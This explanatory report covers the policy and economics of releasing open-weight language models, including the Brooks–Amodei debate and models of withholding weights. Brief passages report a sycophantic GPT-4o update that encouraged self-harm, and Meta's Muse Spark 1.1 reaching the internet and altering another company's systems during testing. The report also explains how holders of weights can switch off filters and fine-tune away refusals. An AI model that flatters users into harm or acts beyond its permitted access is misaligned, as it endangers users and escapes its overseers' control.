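# Open-weight language models: what releasing the weights does to innovation and to safety

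## What releasing a model's weights means

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers or a partner's and sell access, which makes the model closed.

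In late 2026 the leading closed developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The largest open-weight models come mostly from the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). Outside China, the main publishers include Nvidia (Nemotron) and the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026). Some companies develop both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, after launching the Muse Spark line as closed.

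Developers who withhold their models' weights often cite safety, and critics respond that this caution does more harm than it prevents. Both claims depend on what others receive when a developer releases the weights.

### Training, running and fine-tuning

A model processes text as tokens, each about a word or part of one. It converts every token into a list of numbers, combines these with its weights through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for each token that could come next. Training begins with random weights. A computer feeds the model some text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain information about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and Python, and the model can run without the training text.

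Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts. The final training run is a small part of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Budgets have grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, which covers more than training, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

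A downloader skips all of that and pays only to run the model, which mainly requires memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by an analyst firm, rates local use of K3 as very unlikely. Meta, by contrast, designed its small Muse Glimmer models for laptops. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reported these figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), citing Hugging Face's summer report.

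Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a language or how to draft contracts. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If the model has a d-by-d grid of weights W, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B (d by r) and A (r by d), so the altered model computes with W + BA. With d = 8,000 and r = 16, that means training 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to retrain the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, as cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Llama 2 dates from 2023, and that price does not apply to today's largest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, notes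 that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts millions of questions to a strong model and uses the answers to train its own. Companies do this with their own models, as Google did in making Gemma from Gemini, but they can also partly copy the behaviour of a competitor's model this way, even when its weights are private. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude.

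### What a holder of the weights can do

Someone who has a model's weights has the whole model, while a customer of a hosted model only sends it text and receives text back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the dangers of release to that difference.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. They can also examine the intermediate values the model computes. Researchers need these values to study how a model arrives at an answer, and hosted interfaces do not supply everything this work requires. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, compress it or remove parts of it. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but Kapoor and colleagues found such services more expensive and more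 restrictive, since the developer decides which methods to allow.

Releasing the weights also lets researchers repeat old experiments, because a saved copy will still be the same model in ten years. Closed developers regularly retire old versions, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used them.

### What the developer gives up

Many of the safeguards on a hosted model are separate from its weights. The developer can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that a developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off. Once the weights are released, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model or trace a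 harmful use to its source. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, though fine-tuning can remove it.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over 3 million times a month. If someone finds a fault in an open model, the developer can publish a repaired version and hope that people adopt it. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot withdraw them afterward.

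The platforms that distribute and host open models keep some control over them. Hugging Face can delete a version that someone has modified for harm, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. Companies that host open models for paying customers know which models they serve, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. This option probably matters more now than when they wrote, because a model as large as Kimi K3 leads most of its users to rely on a host.

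### From hosted access to full publication

Developers can offer several levels of access between a chat window and a complete public record of how a model was made. The table adapts the levels in the *International AI Safety Report*. Its newer examples come mainly from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo models at the non-profit institute Ai2.

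| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An application | Use the model through one product | Midjourney v7 (images) |
| An interface for programs (API) | Build the model into other software | Anthropic's Claude |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights | Download, run, inspect and retrain | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
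| Weights and much of the data | Study part of what the model learned from | Nvidia's Nemotron |
| Weights, data and code | Attempt to rebuild the model from scratch | Ai2's Olmo 3 |

Companies and journalists often call everything in the lower half "open source", which overstates how open those releases are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with weights, code and "sufficiently detailed data information" (quoted in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied that information about data.

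Without the training data, a researcher who has a model's weights cannot trace a bias to the text that caused it or check whether the model was trained on the questions used to test it. The missing data matters much less to the risk of misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

### Licences

Published weights usually come with a licence, which Lambert classes as permissive or custom. A permissive licence lets people use, modify and resell the model as long as they keep its notice attached. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence and gpt-oss uses Apache 2.0, both originally software licences. Nvidia has licensed 19 models under OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation wrote to cover weights, data and code together.

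Custom licences add conditions. Under Kimi K3's licence, businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million. Llama 4's licence requires the words "Built with Llama" on products, and MiniMax M3's includes an acceptable-use policy. Over 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive terms, according to Hugging Face data in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Terms can also change between versions. Moonshot tightened its licence between K2 and K3, while Google dropped its custom terms when it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0.

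It is doubtful how far these licence terms are binding. Courts have tested few of them, and RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited. Licences do little to stop someone who already intends a crime, though they can influence a company with lawyers and customers.

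### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. For example, an open model can help a fraudster write a convincing email, but so can a closed model, an older open model or a template from the web.

In 2023, researchers at MIT examined what an open model could tell a malicious user about making pandemic pathogens and concluded that society should avoid the spread of weights, but they had not compared the model with an ordinary internet search. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison, and neither found that people with the language models of the day did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

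Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for such an analysis. One of their worked examples is the automated search for security holes in software:

1. **Identify the threat.** Attackers, from lone hackers to states, use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it fails. They need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them.
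3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools to find flaws first, layer their protections and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at this with open models. Nor was a closed model a sure barrier, because looking for flaws is often legitimate work and a monitor struggles to tell the two apart.
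5. **Ask how easily defenders could meet the new risk.** Language models can help them too, for instance by extending how much of a program a fuzzer reaches.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attack.

They judged the marginal risk to be low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people, where open models had already done documented harm and defences looked weak.

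The conclusion about security vulnerabilities relied heavily on the sixth step, and that part is now out of date. Anthropic has since declined to make a model called Mythos public. RedMonk reports that the company was concerned attackers could easily use it to find and exploit vulnerabilities. An analyst today would have to redo the work from step four onward.

Even when done well, the exercise is not enough to decide whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the benefits of a release, what would be lost by forgoing one, and dangers nobody has thought of. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every release added 2% to the existing risk, each increase might look acceptable, but twenty releases would raise the total by almost half. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of this kind of accumulation.

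### Two meanings of innovation

Researchers measure frontier progress and downstream innovation separately, but claims that openness speeds up innovation, or that caution slows it, combine the two. Frontier progress is improvement in the most capable models at a given date. Downstream innovation is what people make from existing models, including adapted versions, products, scientific papers, and tools for languages and trades that a large developer would pass over.

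Publishing weights helps downstream innovation because others can build on the model without paying to train it. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, 华尔街见闻 reported. However, Kapoor and colleagues write that the developer of an open model generally does not see how people use it, and so misses the feedback that helps closed developers improve their models.

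It is uncertain whether releasing weights speeds up or slows down frontier progress. It could slow progress by giving companies less reason to pay for exploration. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." But a rival that can see what worked may skip costly experiments and put its money into something new. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of such savings in company accounts, reasoning that a follower should devote a larger share of its research computing to final training runs. MiniMax did, at 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, at 12.3%. Estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, cannot settle the matter, and followers may learn from the frontier through publications, rumours or distillation as easily as through weights.

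Researchers usually track the frontier through the test scores of the best models, and downstream work through counts of derivatives, papers or users. Raw counts overstate downstream work. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the Hugging Face data, 85.6% of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. A large number of derivatives is good evidence that people can easily adapt a model, but weak evidence that anyone uses the results.

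## The arguments over holding frontier weights back

The main parties to the open-weights debate accept that developers can safely publish weaker models. They disagree about whether developers should also publish their most capable models, and whether governments should test those models first or block some releases.

The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as Lawfare reported. Technology companies responded with an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories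 in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*.

### Brooks's case for openness at the frontier

Some of the letter's main arguments had appeared a year earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta, long a champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models closed. The policy researcher Ben Brooks saw an unspoken consensus in these decisions. His argument, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), runs as follows:

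1. AI companies are settling on open models behind the frontier and closed models at it, and they justify the gap by uncertainty about what frontier models might do.
2. Anyone who wants to restrict a general-purpose technology should have evidence of harm that meets a minimum level of confidence.
3. For frontier models, that evidence is missing.
4. Developers are not the only people who can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.
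5. Keeping open models behind the frontier has a cost, because everyone who needs a capable model must then rent it from a few large companies. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism".

He concludes that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

The first step described American companies better than Chinese ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind an API, but it went back to releasing its top models with Qwen 3.8 (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

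### How much evidence a restriction needs

Brooks based his claim that evidence was missing on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control and described AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders as unclear. He added that the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For software, that judgement is much less convincing now that Anthropic has used its Mythos model to find longstanding vulnerabilities, including some in the operating system OpenBSD. Webster says this changed how the US government assessed the risk.

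A more basic objection is that the confident evidence Brooks asks for might come only after the release that caused the harm. By then it would be too late to undo the release because, as Amodei stresses, nobody can recall published weights.

Brooks acknowledges this problem and proposes testing early. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. Amodei also wants mandatory testing before release, so the two are closer than their conclusions suggest. But Brooks presents testing mainly as an early warning, while Amodei wants the results to determine whether an open model is too risky, though he doesn't say what penalty or prohibition should follow if it is.

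In 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the models' capabilities, compare it with thresholds of concern and act if a model crossed them. This left open models unrestricted, as Brooks would prefer, but also committed the government to looking for reasons to restrict them. The finding predates DeepSeek's R1 and Mythos, so it cannot settle whether restrictions are warranted for models like Kimi K3.

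### Dependence on a few companies

Brooks's point about dependence is partly about trust, because customers of a closed developer have only its word that their data will stay private. The signatories of the July letter extend this to the whole economy. They argue that closed models can be breached, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure".

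For example, six weeks earlier, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A business running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected.

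The argument that open weights reduce single points of failure is strong when the danger is a supplier cutting customers off. It is weaker for hidden faults, since a flaw in a popular open model can pass into thousands of derivatives. Competition among several closed developers would also remove some single points of failure. A company that pays a host to run Kimi K3 still depends on someone else's servers, although it can switch hosts.

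Amodei grants that open weights give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. Brooks concedes that frontier models are so expensive that few companies may be willing to give them away, and those few may do so only for a time.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. Not everyone would see slower progress as a drawback. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

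### Attack and defence

The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also expect outside researchers to find and repair weaknesses that a single company would miss.

Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. In his scenario, a sufficiently capable model helps someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defenders then have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as evidence that this takes years even in the best case, so an attacker with the same model as the defenders would still finish first.

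The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Both sides could therefore be right about their own field. A study showing that open models help security teams would be weak evidence about the risk from pathogens.

Amodei's scenario also depends on testable assumptions. One is that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of laboratory skill. Another is that checks outside the model would fail, including the checks by synthetic DNA companies that Brooks relies on. Amodei presents the scenario as a worry and wants testing to resolve it.

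Developers can also give defenders access to a model without publishing its weights. In a defender-first release, the developer gives the model to chosen security teams before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This avoids arming attackers at the same time, but it leaves out any defender the developer does not know or trust.

### Anthropic's three measures

Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Publishing weights hardly affects this danger, because such a government could train its model in secret. His second fear is misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions. He argues that banning American companies from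 using Chinese open models would not help there either, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. He proposes three measures instead.

**Chip controls.** Amodei would stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which cannot produce enough of its own to overtake American developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. It also describes this shortage as a reason for Beijing to favour open weights, since developers abroad improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Tighter controls might therefore weaken Chinese models but give Chinese companies more reason to publish them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues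 that export controls fail to achieve their aims and should end.

US policy on chip sales to China has both loosened and tightened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China, and some members of Congress want stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

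Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly escape the chip controls. Amodei estimates that industrial-scale distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique but accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, an approach Amodei also endorses. Neither side says exactly where legitimate use ends.

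Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He acknowledges that the system would need to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

### What each side stands to gain

The letter's signatories include companies that profit when more people run models themselves. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for customers. Others, such as DoorDash and Spotify, benefit as buyers if competition lowers prices. Nvidia, which has lobbied for permission to sell to China, also has an interest in opposing chip controls.

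OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed the letter opposing restrictions on open models only after initially abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Signing committed them to little, since the letter contains no request for any company to publish its best model.

Anthropic's revenue depends on closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect that business. Amodei accepts that a ban would shield American developers from competition but says this was never his goal. The measures he does support would also help Anthropic commercially. Limits on distillation would make Claude harder to copy, and chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a large company can afford it more easily than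 a small one that gives its model away.

### Rules in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review that gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the review voluntary "in name only".

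Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House's AI vetting plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attribute this to three people familiar with the policy. The exemption's scope is uncertain because the White House has kept the framework secret. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for models made by American companies. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that officials might review open models later if the models' capabilities jumped.

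MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the exemption makes no sense. During security testing, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a vendor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse it from the same tests. He answers two common objections:

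- *Testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards.* MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. This understates the difference, since a closed developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the account. A better reply is that evaluators can test the model with its safeguards already removed.
- *Nobody can enforce a ban on a model that fails.* MacCarthy notes that most people get open models from Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. This is persuasive for a model as large as Kimi K3. It works less well for small models that run on a laptop, or for foreign groups with their own hardware, and MacCarthy accepts that the foreign problem requires cooperation with China.

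Export controls have a similar limit. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the US government rescinded it before it took effect. According to Cheung and Wang, the government now has no legal tool for controlling published weights. An article in Just Security explains that such controls fit open models badly because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Officials can act more effectively on chips, or on a closed model before anyone publishes its weights. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge, since Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear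 whether weights count as speech.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and emergency orders. An emergency order would come too late for a model whose weights were already public.

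The July version of the FRONTIER Act also builds marginal risk into its definition of catastrophe. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". On one reading, the first open model to provide such help would make it publicly available, and later models offering the same help would fall outside the definition.

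Other proposals would promote American open models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He argues that if the United States gave up on open models, other countries would be left using Chinese ones that may be less safe. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

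The companies that signed a safety accord with Trump in September have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Meta and Nvidia both signed, so auditors may examine some developers whose open models fall outside the government's review.

### China's two aims

In a speech in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged "open source and openness", and Webster notes that his next point called for security and controllability. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them, though some observers concluded from the speech that Beijing had committed itself to open weights.

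Publishing weights currently serves several Chinese interests. Government offices, banks and the military can run a domestic open model offline on sensitive data, with no supplier able to cut them off. Companies gain publicity and foreign users. A manager at Z.ai, quoted by Cheung and Wang, said that Americans "just don't accept your API", so the company had to publish its weights to enter the US market. Start-ups short of chips also struggle to serve many customers while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the current one for those customers.

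Chinese scholars have proposed limits on releasing weights. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers: developers would file basic models with regulators, submit frontier models to security assessments and export controls, and generally keep closed any models that bear on national security. The proposal is not yet law, but the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

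Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent will lead Beijing to restrict releases, because the state already monitors online life closely. He thinks restrictions would more likely follow a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model or a demonstration that one could help create a pathogen. Officials may also feel they can wait, because if Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, as many in Silicon Valley believe, American developers should run into new dangers first. That reasoning would fail if Chinese developers caught up or American companies kept their discoveries secret.

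### The questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much certainty a government should have before it restricts a technology. Much of it depends on facts:

1. **What does a frontier open model add to an attacker's abilities?** Brooks's case weakens if people using one do much better at dangerous tasks than people with older models and the web. Amodei's weakens if they still fail for lack of skill or materials.
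2. **Do attackers or defenders gain more?** In software, the answer depends on whether defenders install repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. In biology, it depends on how quickly countermeasures reach people.
3. **How long do open models take to match closed ones?** Withholding a model for two years would give defenders time to prepare. Withholding it for two months would give them very little.
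4. **Can tests before release predict what people will do with altered models?** Brooks and Amodei both rely on such tests, which are of little use if later fine-tuning adds abilities that the evaluators missed.
5. **What can people build with weights that they could not build through an API?** If the answer is very little, dependence on closed developers costs less than Brooks fears.
6. **Does publishing weights reduce investment in the frontier?** Ball's objection requires investors to pull back when free models take customers from closed ones.
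7. **Does restraint by one developer reduce what is available?** It achieves little if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model, and Beijing's decisions now affect how likely that is.

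## Economic models of release and restraint

Economists and computer scientists have modelled several of the disputed questions, including who is delayed when a developer withholds a language model's weights, whether one developer's restraint slows the others, and what happens when a government requires openness. They specify the actors and their goals, then derive how the actors will behave. This can establish which quantities determine the answer and how they combine, but not what their values are. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the results depend on assumptions and many of the numbers are illustrative.

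### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. Three groups would use it:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for another route if the laboratory withholds the model. They may steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a comparable foreign release.
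- **Defenders**, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain shared software, also look for substitutes, but often with less money and fewer routes open to them.
- **Opportunists** misuse a model that is easy to get but make little effort to find one that isn't.

Each group finds an adequate substitute after a random time. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once, so by year t the release has added the full gain in capability multiplied by that chance. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders.

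| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of the full gain that release adds after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |

These figures describe a single date. To compare whole periods, Commey adds up the time each group has access and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. Permanent access from today is worth 1/ρ discounted years. A group that has to find a substitute gets, on average:

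A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, immediate access amounts to 2.86 discounted years of access. Under restriction, sophisticated attackers get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90. Withholding therefore reduces attackers' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by 0.95, so it delays defenders more.

This result holds only if attackers find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders. If attackers found them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82% of the full gain for attackers after a year, but only 22% for defenders.

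### Why faster attackers do not settle the question

At the assumed rates, defenders gain more from release than sophisticated attackers do, but opportunists gain the most. After one year, defenders are ahead of sophisticated attackers by 11% of the full gain (50% minus 39%). Suppose that a given amount of capability prevents as much damage when defenders use it as it causes when sophisticated attackers use it. Release then does more good than harm only if opportunists cause less than about 11% as much damage with the same capability. This is possible because opportunists are less skilled, but there may be a great many of them. The calculation also leaves out the harm that could result because released weights can't be recalled.

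Commey's full model includes that cost and the other benefits of access, such as privacy, competition and local control. It compares four policies and scores them in arbitrary units, where closer to zero is better. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy came first.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Score with the main assumptions | Share of combinations won |
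|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first release | Chosen defenders at once, everyone later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | Approved users, through a host or similar gate | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the model, sophisticated attackers strip out the safeguards on open weights. Safeguards also make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective, but they still improve the score because they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Both percentages are assumptions. If misuse were very low, safeguards would have little to deter and minimally restricted weights would score better.

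The ranking depends heavily on the non-security benefits. Under the main assumptions, safeguarded open weights have a yearly benefit of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for controlled access. If all four policies had a benefit of 0.08 and nothing else changed, controlled access would rank first. Someone who accepts every assumption about attackers and defenders could still reject the conclusion about release. Commey calls the ordering of these benefits the model's most consequential structural assumption.

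The result also depends on other assumptions. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of the combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. When attackers find substitutes faster, controlled access's share falls from 25.3% to 12.9%, because withholding the weights then achieves less. The share for safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the assumed benefit of having many independent defenders grows.

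The percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access comes out ahead in 7.7% of input combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute.
2. How long defenders need, and what it costs them to obtain and use one legally.
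3. How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection broad participation produces, and how the cost of defence compares with the cost of attack.
6. How often hosted services refuse legitimate defensive work, and how quickly they can make an exception.

Measuring the capability lag between closed and open models does not answer the first two questions. Even if a comparable open model exists, a small defender may be unable to run it. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. When Commey allows for delays in putting the weights to use, immediate release with safeguards is better than a defender-first release only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers do.

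### How much a head start is worth

A defender-first release gives defenders a head start only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey assumes that defenders deploy repairs at a rate of 2.5 a year, which takes them about five months on average. If the attackers' rate is 0.95 a year, a six-month embargo succeeds 60% of the time, and no embargo succeeds more than 72% of the time. If defenders were slower (0.5) and attackers much faster (4), a one-year embargo would succeed only 11% of the time. A long embargo is therefore of little use to defenders who are slow to install repairs.

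A second model, from *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), supports defender-first release much more firmly. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

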